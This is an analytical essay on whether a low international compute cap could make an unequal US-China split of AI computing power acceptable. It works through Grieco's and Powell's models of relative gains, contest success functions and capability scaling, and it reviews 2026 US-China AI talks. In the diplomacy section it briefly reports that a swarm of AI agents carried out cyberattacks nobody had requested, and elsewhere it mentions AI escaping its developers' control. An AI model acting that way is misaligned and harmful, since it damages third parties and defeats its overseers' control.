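# Capping AI compute below the level that would give either rival state a decisive advantage

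## Compute caps, unequal shares and the argument for a low ceiling

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that a state, or the companies inside it, may use to build or run artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed such caps mainly to slow the development of dangerous AI, and the two states whose consent matters most are the United States and China. The United States has roughly nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so any cap raises the question of how much each state may have. The state with the smaller share may refuse a deal that would leave it safer, because it fears what its rival could do with the larger share. One answer is to set the cap too low for either state to build AI that could overpower the other. It should then matter little which state has more computing power.

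Compute is the field's shorthand for this computing power, which comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Developers train a model by running data through it over and over, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. The same chips then run the finished model for its users. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the country with the most compute has advantages in training the most advanced systems, deploying them at scale and running the experiments that lead to better methods. Those experiments complicate any cap, because better algorithms let the same number of FLOP produce a more capable model. Analysts therefore also speak of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for such improvements.

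Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications of those models, which may one day include manufacturing and weapons. The fear is about the applications, which a cap on compute would affect only indirectly, and much of the difficulty lies in the steps between the two.

### Run limits, quotas and the ratio

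A run limit caps the FLOP that may be used to train any one model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement of this type between the NATO states and China, with a limit that rises in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. A quota caps the total compute that one state may hold or use for any purpose.

The difference between a run limit and a quota is large in practice, because training the leading models takes only part of a country's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that American companies used a fraction of their compute for such training. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many, and each costs more. In this analogy, a run limit restricts only how good the flagship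 may be, while a quota restricts only the number of production lines.

An agreement between unequal powers must either set a new compute ratio, meaning one state's quota divided by the other's, or accept the existing one. Suppose the United States holds nine units of compute and China one. Equal quotas of one unit would require the United States to give up eight-ninths of its stock and China nothing. If both sides halved their holdings, the sacrifice would be proportionate, but the treaty would preserve the nine-to-one ratio, and Beijing would have reason to see that as permanent second place. Equal quotas of five units would let China grow to five times its current stock while the United States gave up almost half of its own.

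A limit on compute per training run leaves the existing ratio of compute between states unchanged, even though the same limit applies to everyone. A state with nine times the compute can carry out nine times as many training runs at the limit, or run nine times as many copies of a resulting model.

### Relative gains and decisive advantage

A state's relative gain is what it gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets. Suppose a deal spares two states, A and B, a disaster, which is worth 10 to each. A has the larger quota and earns another 5 from the extra AI it can run, so A gains 15 and B gains 10. If B's government cared only about its own total, it would sign. But if A could turn its extra 5 into weapons or hacking tools and later use them to extract 12 from B, B would end up 2 worse off than with no deal and should refuse. If A could never extract more than 3, B would still come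 out 7 ahead. The argument for a low ceiling is that it keeps the amount A could extract small without anyone having to equalise the quotas.

The largest possible loss of this kind is to a rival with a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into the AI debate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. Between two states, a smaller lead is enough if it lets one overpower or permanently coerce the other at acceptable cost. The cost matters because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. A state that can retaliate with these weapons after absorbing a first attack, known as a second-strike capability, can make even a successful assault ruinous for the attacker.

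The decisive level is the level of AI capability from which a lead could become a decisive advantage. The danger level is the level at which AI risks catastrophe whoever holds it, for instance because its developers lose control of it. The two levels may differ. A system that escapes its developers' control might do great damage but have little military use, and a formidable weapon might remain fully under control. Most proposed caps aim to keep AI below the danger level. A cap that achieves this also keeps both states below the decisive level only if the decisive level is at least as high as the danger level.

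### How far apart the two countries are

Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the US advantage over China in compute at about nine to one in October 2026. The gap between individual companies is smaller, with a leading US laboratory having around 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Earlier national estimates are similar. In May 2025 RAND estimated that the United States had 77 per cent of compute capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six to one, and Astral Codex Ten later put the ratio at ten to one. Because these estimates were made separately, they are not good evidence of a trend.

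The gap between the best models is much narrower than the gap in compute. In July 2026, Finke assumed that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing an estimate from earlier that year. Parrack likewise puts the US lead at a few months in research and development and several years in compute.

A limit on training runs affects the seven-month gap, because it restricts how capable the best model can be, but it leaves the nine-to-one compute ratio unchanged. Parrack argues that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could deploy roughly nine times as many AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a common run limit would still have to worry about that advantage.

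The ratio is also partly a result of American policy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license is the H200, from the company's second tier. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Some developers also want the ratio kept high for safety reasons. Anthropic, one of the leading US laboratories, argued in 2026 that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if America has defended its compute advantage. On that view talks depend on a large ratio, so it would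 be awkward for America to offer to reduce it as part of them.

### The diplomatic record of 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the year's most prominent appeal to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for this because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for pacing.

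Pacing is milder than a treaty cap. Amodei ruled out a halt to training and wanted the extra time without giving up the American lead. Parrack mentions a compute cap as one method, but it would limit the compute laboratories use for research and leave them free to deploy as much AI as they like.

Meanwhile, China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Before Xi Jinping's later state visit to Washington, Donald Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

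The visit produced modest results. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua matches the American account on both points and adds that the next round will be in November.

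Both sides expressed reservations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the bilateral talks but wants the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

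Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

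It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as upcoming, and a week later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still gave November as the planned date.

Neither government has disclosed any negotiations over a compute limit, which would go far beyond the topics planned or expected for their AI dialogue. Bessent's plans covered testing models before release and warning of serious incidents, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected talks on how to grade risks, report incidents and bring in other countries.

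### The argument in four premises

No single text states the whole argument for a low ceiling. Various authors supply parts of it, usually while arguing for something else. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. States mind unequal shares of compute because a rival could use a lead against them.
2. There is a level of AI capability below which no lead that either state could attain would let it overpower or permanently coerce the other.
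3. A compute cap can hold both states below that level.
4. Both governments believe that the cap does so, and that it will go on doing so.

If all four hold, neither government has a strong security reason to reject a cap over the ratio alone.

American officials accept something like the first premise. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent called US laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the argument depends on the word "because". A government may also want the larger share for growth or prestige, and a low ceiling would not reassure it about either.

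Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a claim close to the second premise. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. If he is right, a decisive level exists somewhere, but it does not follow that everything below that level is safe however the two states divide the compute. A state can lead by having better models or by running more copies of them. Parrack counts the number of copies as a real strategic asset, since with nine times the compute, the United States could set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still have more AI everywhere else. Someone who defends the second premise has to show that a large quantity of weaker AI cannot do what one much stronger system might.

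Finke comes closest to supplying the third, since his agreement rests on a run limit, and other authors have proposed specific figures in FLOP. But he proposes the limit because of a danger he thinks all of humanity faces, so he does not need to ask where the decisive level lies. He also accepts that a run limit would not stop progress, even if it were lower than the compute developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Under a ceiling fixed in FLOP, capability could therefore rise from well below the decisive level to above it without either side breaking the agreement.

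The fourth premise, which is about belief, is indispensable to the argument, but nobody in this literature seems to defend it directly. In the example of A and B, B's decision depends on what B thinks A could extract. If A is sure that the figure is 3 and B suspects 12, B refuses, even if A is right. Finke expects states to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in most areas of policy, and Yuyuan Tantian observes that joint action is impossible while the two sides define a major risk differently. They have yet to agree on that definition, let alone on a decisive level. Beliefs about how long the cap will last also matter. A government that expects it to collapse in five years will base its decision on the race that would follow, which the United States would start with whatever multiple of China's compute the agreement had let it keep.

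## When a rival's larger gain is a threat

According to the first premise, states mind unequal shares of compute because they fear what a rival could do with a lead. Whether they do is one case of a broader question that scholars of international relations debated in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Realists, who expect conflict wherever no higher authority can enforce promises, argued that a state judges a deal largely by how its own gain compares with its rival's. Liberal institutionalists argued that a state looks mainly at its own gain, so states can cooperate even without such an authority.

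### Grieco's formula

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, put the realist case. With nobody above them to keep the peace, he argued, states distrust one another and act as "defensive positionalists", whose first aim is to stop others from gaining ground on them. Such a state will stay out of an arrangement that would bring it large benefits if it expects its partners to benefit more. He expressed the idea in a formula:

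U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state itself gains from the deal, W is what its partner gains, and U is the value the state places on the outcome. The state's sensitivity to gaps is k, so each unit by which it falls behind its partner lowers U by k. Grieco assumed that k is above zero for every pair of states, including allies.

In the earlier example, the deal gave A 15 and B 10. B values it at 10 − 5k, so B refuses once k passes 2. A values it at 15 + 5k, so A likes the deal more the more it cares about gaps. More generally, the trailing state refuses when k is greater than V divided by W − V. When k is very large, the trailing state's own gain hardly affects its decision, so it refuses almost any unequal deal.

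If negotiators lower the ceiling and this halves both sides' gains from the agreement, B's valuation becomes 5 − 2.5k, which still turns negative once k exceeds 2. Shrinking all the gains in proportion therefore never turns a refusal into an acceptance. A lower ceiling helps if it shrinks only A's extra gain and leaves the shared benefit of 10 unchanged. If the extra falls from 5 to 1, B refuses only when k is above 10. But a government with a k of 12 would still refuse, even with proof that A could do nothing harmful with its extra unit, because the formula has no term for what a lead can be used for.

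Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the basic tenets of realism but thought the formula failed to express what Grieco meant. In his prose, Grieco describes a state that refuses whenever it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout tried the formula on a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, with k at 0.7. The first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, and accepts, although its partner gets more than twice as much. Grieco also gave no formula for k, a gap that Halás later tried to fill in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*. Without one, an analyst can explain any refusal after the event by choosing a large enough k.

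Lieshout's other complaint, which is more relevant to compute, is that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. A cap that averts an AI catastrophe resembles such an alliance, provided that both governments believe the catastrophe would happen without the cap. If one of them doubts this, its rival's larger gain is as much of an obstacle as before.

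### Powell's two periods

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, not their preferences. Economists treat firms in much the same way. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's online essay, explains that economists assume a competitive firm and a monopolist both want to maximise profit, but behave differently because their markets differ. Powell's states likewise care only about their own total gains, which amounts to setting k, the weight on relative gains, at zero.

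His model has two periods. In the first, each state chooses whether to cooperate, for instance by keeping its tariffs low. Cooperation leaves both better off, but one may gain more than the other. Each state then chooses whether to use force, and the odds favour whichever gained more. If neither attacks, they deal with each other again in the second period, when a state can punish a partner that cheated in the first.

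Solving such a model starts with the later choice. If the state with the larger gain would lose so much by fighting that it would leave its rival alone, the gap is harmless, and the trailing state cooperates for its own gain. If the leading state would lose little by fighting, it would use its lead to conquer its rival. The trailing state foresees this and refuses to cooperate in the first period, although the deal would have made it richer for a while. It cares only about its own total, including what it would later lose to the rival, but an observer would wrongly conclude that it cares about relative gains.

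The possibility of force also undermines the usual case for long-term cooperation. The online essay illustrates that case with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. In its version, each player loses 5 per round if both cheat but only 1 if both cooperate, for a total of 15 versus 3 over three rounds. This comparison assumes that all three rounds are played. According to the essay, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma when one player can eliminate the other, because the victim has no later round in which to retaliate.

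The low-ceiling argument rests on Powell's theoretical result. If unequal gains block cooperation only when a state can exploit them by force, negotiators can leave the shares unequal and make exploitation not worthwhile. In Powell's model, the cost of fighting determines whether exploitation is worthwhile. A compute cap would mainly affect the leading state's chance of winning, which is the other quantity in the calculation.

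### When an attack pays

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, gives a condition that shows how the two quantities combine. Two states divide something with a total value of 1, which may be territory or, more broadly, all the benefits of the international order. One of them holds a share s. If it attacks, it has a probability p of taking everything and otherwise loses everything, and it bears a cost c in either case. An attack is therefore worth p − c on average, and it pays when

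p − c > s

If each state holds half (s = 0.5) and attacking costs 0.2, a state gains by attacking only when its chance of winning is above 0.7, so it can be clearly stronger than its rival and still have no reason to attack. Suppose unequal compute quotas raise the stronger state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. An attack would then yield 0.45, less than the 0.5 the state already has, so it stays at peace. If the same quotas raised its chance to 0.9, an attack would yield 0.7 and would be worthwhile.

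A cap has to keep both states from expecting to gain by attacking. If one state would win a war with probability p, the other would win with probability 1 − p. When each holds half the prize and fighting would cost each 0.2 of the prize's value, neither expects to gain by attacking as long as p stays between 0.3 and 0.7. The width of this range is the sum of the two states' costs of fighting. The two states can never both expect to gain from war at the same time, because together they already hold the whole prize, and their combined expected winnings would be the whole prize minus those costs.

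The attacker's losses from fighting therefore matter as much as its odds of winning. If those losses would equal half of the total or more, attacking leaves it no better off in this example, even when victory is certain. A nuclear exchange would presumably do at least that much damage, so two states with secure second-strike forces can have very unequal compute without either having to fear conquest. The danger would come from AI that reduced the attacker's losses, for example by helping one state find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons. With the odds still at 0.65, a fall in losses from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the value of an attack to 0.55 and makes it worthwhile. A compute ceiling would therefore fail if it kept the odds fairly even but let the attacker's losses collapse.

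Two of Powell's simplifications also affect where the threshold lies. He allows states to be averse to risk, which means they value a secure half at more than half of the whole. If a state values that half at 0.6 of the whole, its chance of winning has to exceed 0.8 before attacking is worthwhile. But he also treats the losses from war as permanent. A victor that could rebuild within a decade and keep its winnings for good would lose less overall, so a smaller lead would make attacking worthwhile. The second point is more worrying for AI, where the fear is that a rival could coerce others permanently.

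### What a threat can extract

A state can profit from its advantage without attacking. In Powell's 1996 model, two states bargain through offers and counteroffers, and either may resort to force instead of accepting. He calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to its present share. If neither is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten war and the division stays as it is. If one is dissatisfied and each knows the other's costs, the satisfied state concedes just enough to remove its opponent's incentive to fight. For risk-neutral states, that means giving the opponent a share of p − c, its probability of winning minus its cost of fighting. War breaks out in the model only if the conceding state is unsure how willing its opponent is to fight and offers too little.

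With the numbers of the example, in which each state starts with half and attacking costs 0.2, the stronger state's position looks like this:

| Chance of winning | Value of an attack | Most that a threat can extract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The weaker state loses nothing as its rival's chance of winning rises from even odds to 0.7. Above 0.7, each further point of advantage transfers a point of the prize to the rival. The loss therefore grows gradually from the threshold, which helps a little in setting a cap, because a cap set slightly too high exposes the weaker state to only a small loss.

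This reassuring result also depends on Powell's assumption that the terms of a settlement do not alter the balance of power, so a state that wins territory is no stronger for having it. Powell notes that another theorist, R. Harrison Wagner, thinks such shifts may be an important cause of war. Compute clearly adds to its owner's power. Suppose the stronger state, with a 0.75 chance of winning, uses its threat to obtain chips worth 0.05. If those chips raise its chance to 0.85, an attack is worth 0.65 to it but its share is only 0.55, so it can demand another 0.10. Small losses just above the threshold can then build up into large ones. A weaker state that foresees this has reason to resist the first demand, or to reject any cap that would bring it near the threshold.

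Powell also finds that war is least likely when the distribution of power mirrors the existing distribution of benefits, whether or not that is equal. Some realists instead expect peace when power is evenly balanced, and others when one state is clearly dominant. Suppose that the United States enjoys 0.7 of the benefits and China 0.3, that each would lose 0.1 in a war whatever the outcome, and that America's chance of winning is also 0.7. Neither would gain by fighting. If equal quotas then made the odds even, an attack would be worth 0.4 to China, more than the 0.3 it has, and Beijing could extract 0.1 by threatening war. Washington would therefore have the same reason to reject equal quotas that Beijing has to reject unequal ones. A ceiling low enough that quotas barely affect the odds would remove both objections.

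### Other reasons to mind a gap

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) is an exchange among the main participants in this debate, Grieco, Powell and Snidal. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons for a state to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Powell replied by discussing the advantages of choosing one set of assumptions about preferences and constraints over another.

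Grieco's objection has some force for compute, since a lead is useful for much besides war. The United States already restricts the chips that China can buy, and a state that ran most of the world's AI could restrict access to that too. A defender of the low ceiling can try to answer the objection by counting every form of coercion as an attack. The inequality still holds, but embargoes do far less harm to the sender than wars. An embargo that harms the sender by 0.01 and has an even chance of winning a concession worth 0.05 brings in 0.025 on average, so it is worthwhile even without great superiority. No plausible cap would rule out that kind of pressure. At most, a low ceiling can protect the weaker state from losing nearly everything. That state would have to accept the smaller losses to avoid a catastrophe, or get compensation for them elsewhere in the treaty.

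A government may also hold out for a larger quota even if it doesn't fear its rival. Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but can take longer to reach. The longer a division will last, the more a good share is worth, and the longer each side will wait for the other to give way. A compute cap would be meant to last for many years. If Beijing rejected a nine-to-one ratio, it might fear American coercion or merely expect a better offer, and the rejection alone wouldn't show which. Lowering the cap would address the objection only if it came from fear.

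Duncan Snidal, the third participant in the 1993 exchange, had argued two years earlier that relative gains impede cooperation most when only two states are involved and matter less as the number grows. For example, a state that gains 10 while its only rival gains 15 has fallen behind by 5. If it has ten rivals and only one of them shares in the deal, its rivals have gained 1.5 on average, so it has gained 8.5 more than its average rival. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions.

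The finding gives little reason for optimism here, because on RAND's 2025 estimate the United States and China together held 89 per cent of compute capacity, which is close to Snidal's worst case of two states. But Snidal also found that even between two states, relative gains do much less damage if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. A cap would meet that condition if each government preferred to keep to it as long as the other did. Both might well prefer this if they expected uncontrolled AI to ruin them, but a government that saw the cap mainly as a limit on its economy would want to cheat.

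According to the online essay, Powell also argued in a 1994 article that the two camps had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment, so it should be explained, not assumed. If he is right, k varies with that environment and is not a fixed trait of governments. It should be high where an attack would nearly be worthwhile and low where it would not, and the first premise holds only where k is high.

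The essay goes further and argues that all gains are relative, because anything worth fighting over can be divided, and a larger share for one side leaves less for the other. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which confirmed the existing line on their disputed border. India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The argument fits compute quotas, at least once negotiators have fixed the total. But a compute cap is also supposed to protect both states from an AI catastrophe, and one state's protection doesn't reduce the other's.

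## How a compute ratio becomes a difference in power

Powell's model takes a state's chance of winning as given. Whether lowering a compute cap does any good depends on how compute affects that chance. If the chance depends on the ratio of the two states' compute, quotas of 0.9 and 0.1 are as lopsided as quotas of 9 and 1. If it depends on the difference, the smaller quotas are far safer.

Economists describe this step with contest success functions, formulas that convert what two rivals commit to a struggle into each one's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared formulas based on the ratio of the two commitments with formulas based on the difference between them.

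### Three ways to turn strength into odds

In the ratio form, a side that commits x against a rival's y wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m sets how strongly the odds favour the larger side. With m at 1 and shares of 9 and 1, the larger side's chance is 9/10. If a treaty cuts both shares to a tenth of their size, its chance is 0.9/1.0, which is still 0.9. Changing m changes the chance (to 0.75 at m = 0.5 and 0.99 at m = 2), but for any given m it is the same at every ceiling, because any common factor cancels out.

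In the difference form, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

where e is the constant 2.718 and k sets how much each unit of difference matters. Let k be 0.5. Shares of 9 and 1 differ by 8 units, which gives the larger side a 0.98 chance. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by only 0.8, and its chance falls to 0.60.

A threshold form would work differently again. Compute has no effect on the odds until one side crosses some fixed level, and a side that crosses it alone wins. Neither of Hirshleifer's families has this property. He does mention the standard equations of military combat, in which the larger force is certain to win, but there the jump comes where the two forces are equal, not at any absolute size. With the level at 5 units and even odds below it, the three forms compare as follows:

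| Form | Shares of 9 and 1 | Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Difference, k = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Threshold, level = 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The second premise of the argument for a low ceiling requires the threshold form. The difference form supports a weaker version of the argument, in which the danger fades as the ceiling comes down. In the earlier example, each state holds half the prize and loses 0.2 by fighting, so an attack is worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeds 0.7. If k is 0.5, the larger side reaches 0.7 when it is 1.7 units ahead. A nine-to-one split gives it that lead when the two quotas total about 2.1 units, so negotiators would have to cut the total from 10 to about 2. If k were 5, they would have to cut it to 0.2, and any value of k for AI is a guess.

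Under the ratio form, lowering the ceiling doesn't change either side's chance of winning if the ratio between their quotas stays the same. With m at 1, keeping the larger side's chance to 0.7 or less requires a ratio of no more than seven to three. A nine-to-one ratio would meet that limit only if m were below about 0.39, meaning that extra resources brought steeply diminishing returns.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits war under close to ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner tires. Two nuclear powers with an ocean between them and submarines at sea seem closer to the second description. But AI might change these conditions, because software agents don't tire and systems that can search vast amounts of surveillance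 data would leave fewer places to hide. The difference form may therefore describe the contest well only while AI is weak, which would favour a low cap on compute.

Compute is also only part of a state's strength. Suppose each country has 10 units of strength from conventional forces, industry and other sources, and compute adds to this. Even in the ratio form with m at 1, compute shares of 9 and 1 give the larger side 19 units against 11 and a 0.63 chance of winning. If both shares are cut to a tenth, its chance falls to 0.52. A low ceiling would work in this case because it doesn't reduce the two sides' 20 units of other strength. It would fail if AI multiplied the strength of existing forces in proportion to compute. The larger side would then have 10 units multiplied by nine against 10 multiplied by one, which gives it a 0.9 chance again, and cutting both shares equally would not change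 that. Addition seems the better assumption at low levels of capability, because an army with no AI can still fight.

The choice of form also affects how much a state could gain by cheating. Hirshleifer showed that in the ratio form two rivals can never both settle on committing nothing, because the smallest commitment by either would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. Very low caps have a milder version of this problem. Suppose two states are each capped at 5 units of compute and one secretly keeps an extra 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If the cap is 0.1 units, the same hidden 0.9 raises its chance to 0.91. In the difference form with k at 0.5, the hidden compute raises its chance to 0.61 under either cap. If the ratio form applies and compute largely determines who wins, a lower cap therefore requires much better inspection.

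### Capability and the logarithm of compute

So far x and y have stood for compute, but states would compete using the AI they build with it, and AI's capability rises much more slowly than compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale and found that capability grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Multiplying compute by a given factor therefore adds about the same amount of capability on this scale, whatever the starting level.

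Comparing models within families that shared the same algorithms and data isolates the effect of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so a training run nine times as large produces a model about 0.37 higher on the capability scale. The difference is the same whether the runs are 9 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ FLOP or both a thousand times smaller. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year, so a ninefold advantage in training compute was equal to about eight months of progress at the frontier. The 0.168 figure comes from only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the lowest and highest figures among them give about six and ten months.

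Eight months is short because frontier progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. Catching up through algorithms alone takes longer. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a state with one-ninth of its rival's compute needs two years to match what the rival could build at the start, because 3 × 3 = 9. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would need just under a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists that tenfold gain as its highest estimate. Astral Codex Ten likewise equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or half to one generation of models.

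The logarithm also undermines the defence of a low ceiling that relies on the difference form. Suppose that the odds depend on the difference in capability, and that capability is the natural logarithm of compute. With X and Y as the two amounts of compute, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln X − ln Y))) = X^k / (X^k + Y^k)

This is the ratio form with k in place of m. If the odds in a contest depend on the difference in capability, they therefore depend on the ratio of compute, and lowering the ceiling does not change them.

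Equal steps on the scale may not matter equally. Ho and colleagues relate their scale to how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. By their formula, a gap of 0.37 corresponds to tasks nearly four times as long. Under a high ceiling, one state's AI might manage forty-hour tasks and the other's ten-hour tasks. Under a very low ceiling, one might manage four-minute tasks and the other one-minute tasks. The ratio is the same, but it is hard to see how either country could overpower the other with AI that fails at anything longer than four minutes. If a decisive advantage requires AI that can carry out some long and difficult task, both sides can be safe below that point even though the gap on the scale never narrows. But this is the threshold form again, and it has to be based on facts about particular capabilities.

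Better algorithms may also help large runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of basic training has improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Making up for a ninefold difference in compute through better algorithms would take more than five years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one. Under a low ceiling, the state with the smaller quota might therefore take longer to reach its rival's starting point, although the rival's AI would be less dangerous in the meantime.

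### Equal models, unequal numbers

If both countries can carry out a training run at the limit and know the same methods, their best models should be about equally good. But the ninefold difference in the number of copies would remain, because that number rises in direct proportion to the chips that run them, not logarithmically. RAND compares the copies to remote employees whom nobody has met in person, and notes that AI research is one of the jobs they could do.

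How much quality those extra copies can replace is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues offer a formula for it in the case of research work. They measure quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale in different units, and write

effective AI labour = K × e^(γ × index)

where K is the compute that runs the copies. They take γ, which sets the value of quality relative to numbers, to be between 0.15 and 0.3. On those figures, nine times as many copies make up for a model that scores between 7 and 15 points lower on the index. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Nine times the copies would thus compensate for somewhere between about half of that improvement and nearly all of it. The range is rough even by the standards of this subject. It comes from dividing the results of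 two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it out of date.

Because the formula has no threshold, it implies that a country with enough copies of a weak model could match the output of any stronger model. If so, no run limit, however low, would by itself rule out a decisive advantage. The low-ceiling argument has to assume that more copies can't make up for a weaker model, which is clearly true for some work. A thousand people who can't read a language won't be able to translate a poem from it by working together. Other work, such as checking millions of lines of code for flaws, divides easily into independent pieces, so more copies help a great deal. A run limit therefore offers much more protection against dangers that depend on the first kind of work than against those that depend on the second.

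### From more compute to faster research

Parrack suggests that a leading US laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models are equally capable. More compute lets a laboratory run more AI researchers and experiments at once, but research does not divide perfectly among them.

These figures fit a rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same rule in an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, research on new capabilities and safety. So does *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In both models, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. Both papers assume the rule without testing it, so their agreement with Parrack adds little evidence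 for it. Under this rule, a country with nine times its rival's compute would do research three times as fast, provided that each country pooled all its compute.

*Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also expects strongly diminishing returns, but to talent rather than compute. In its model, AI expands the pool of top researchers a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, but progress becomes only 25 times faster because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas on.

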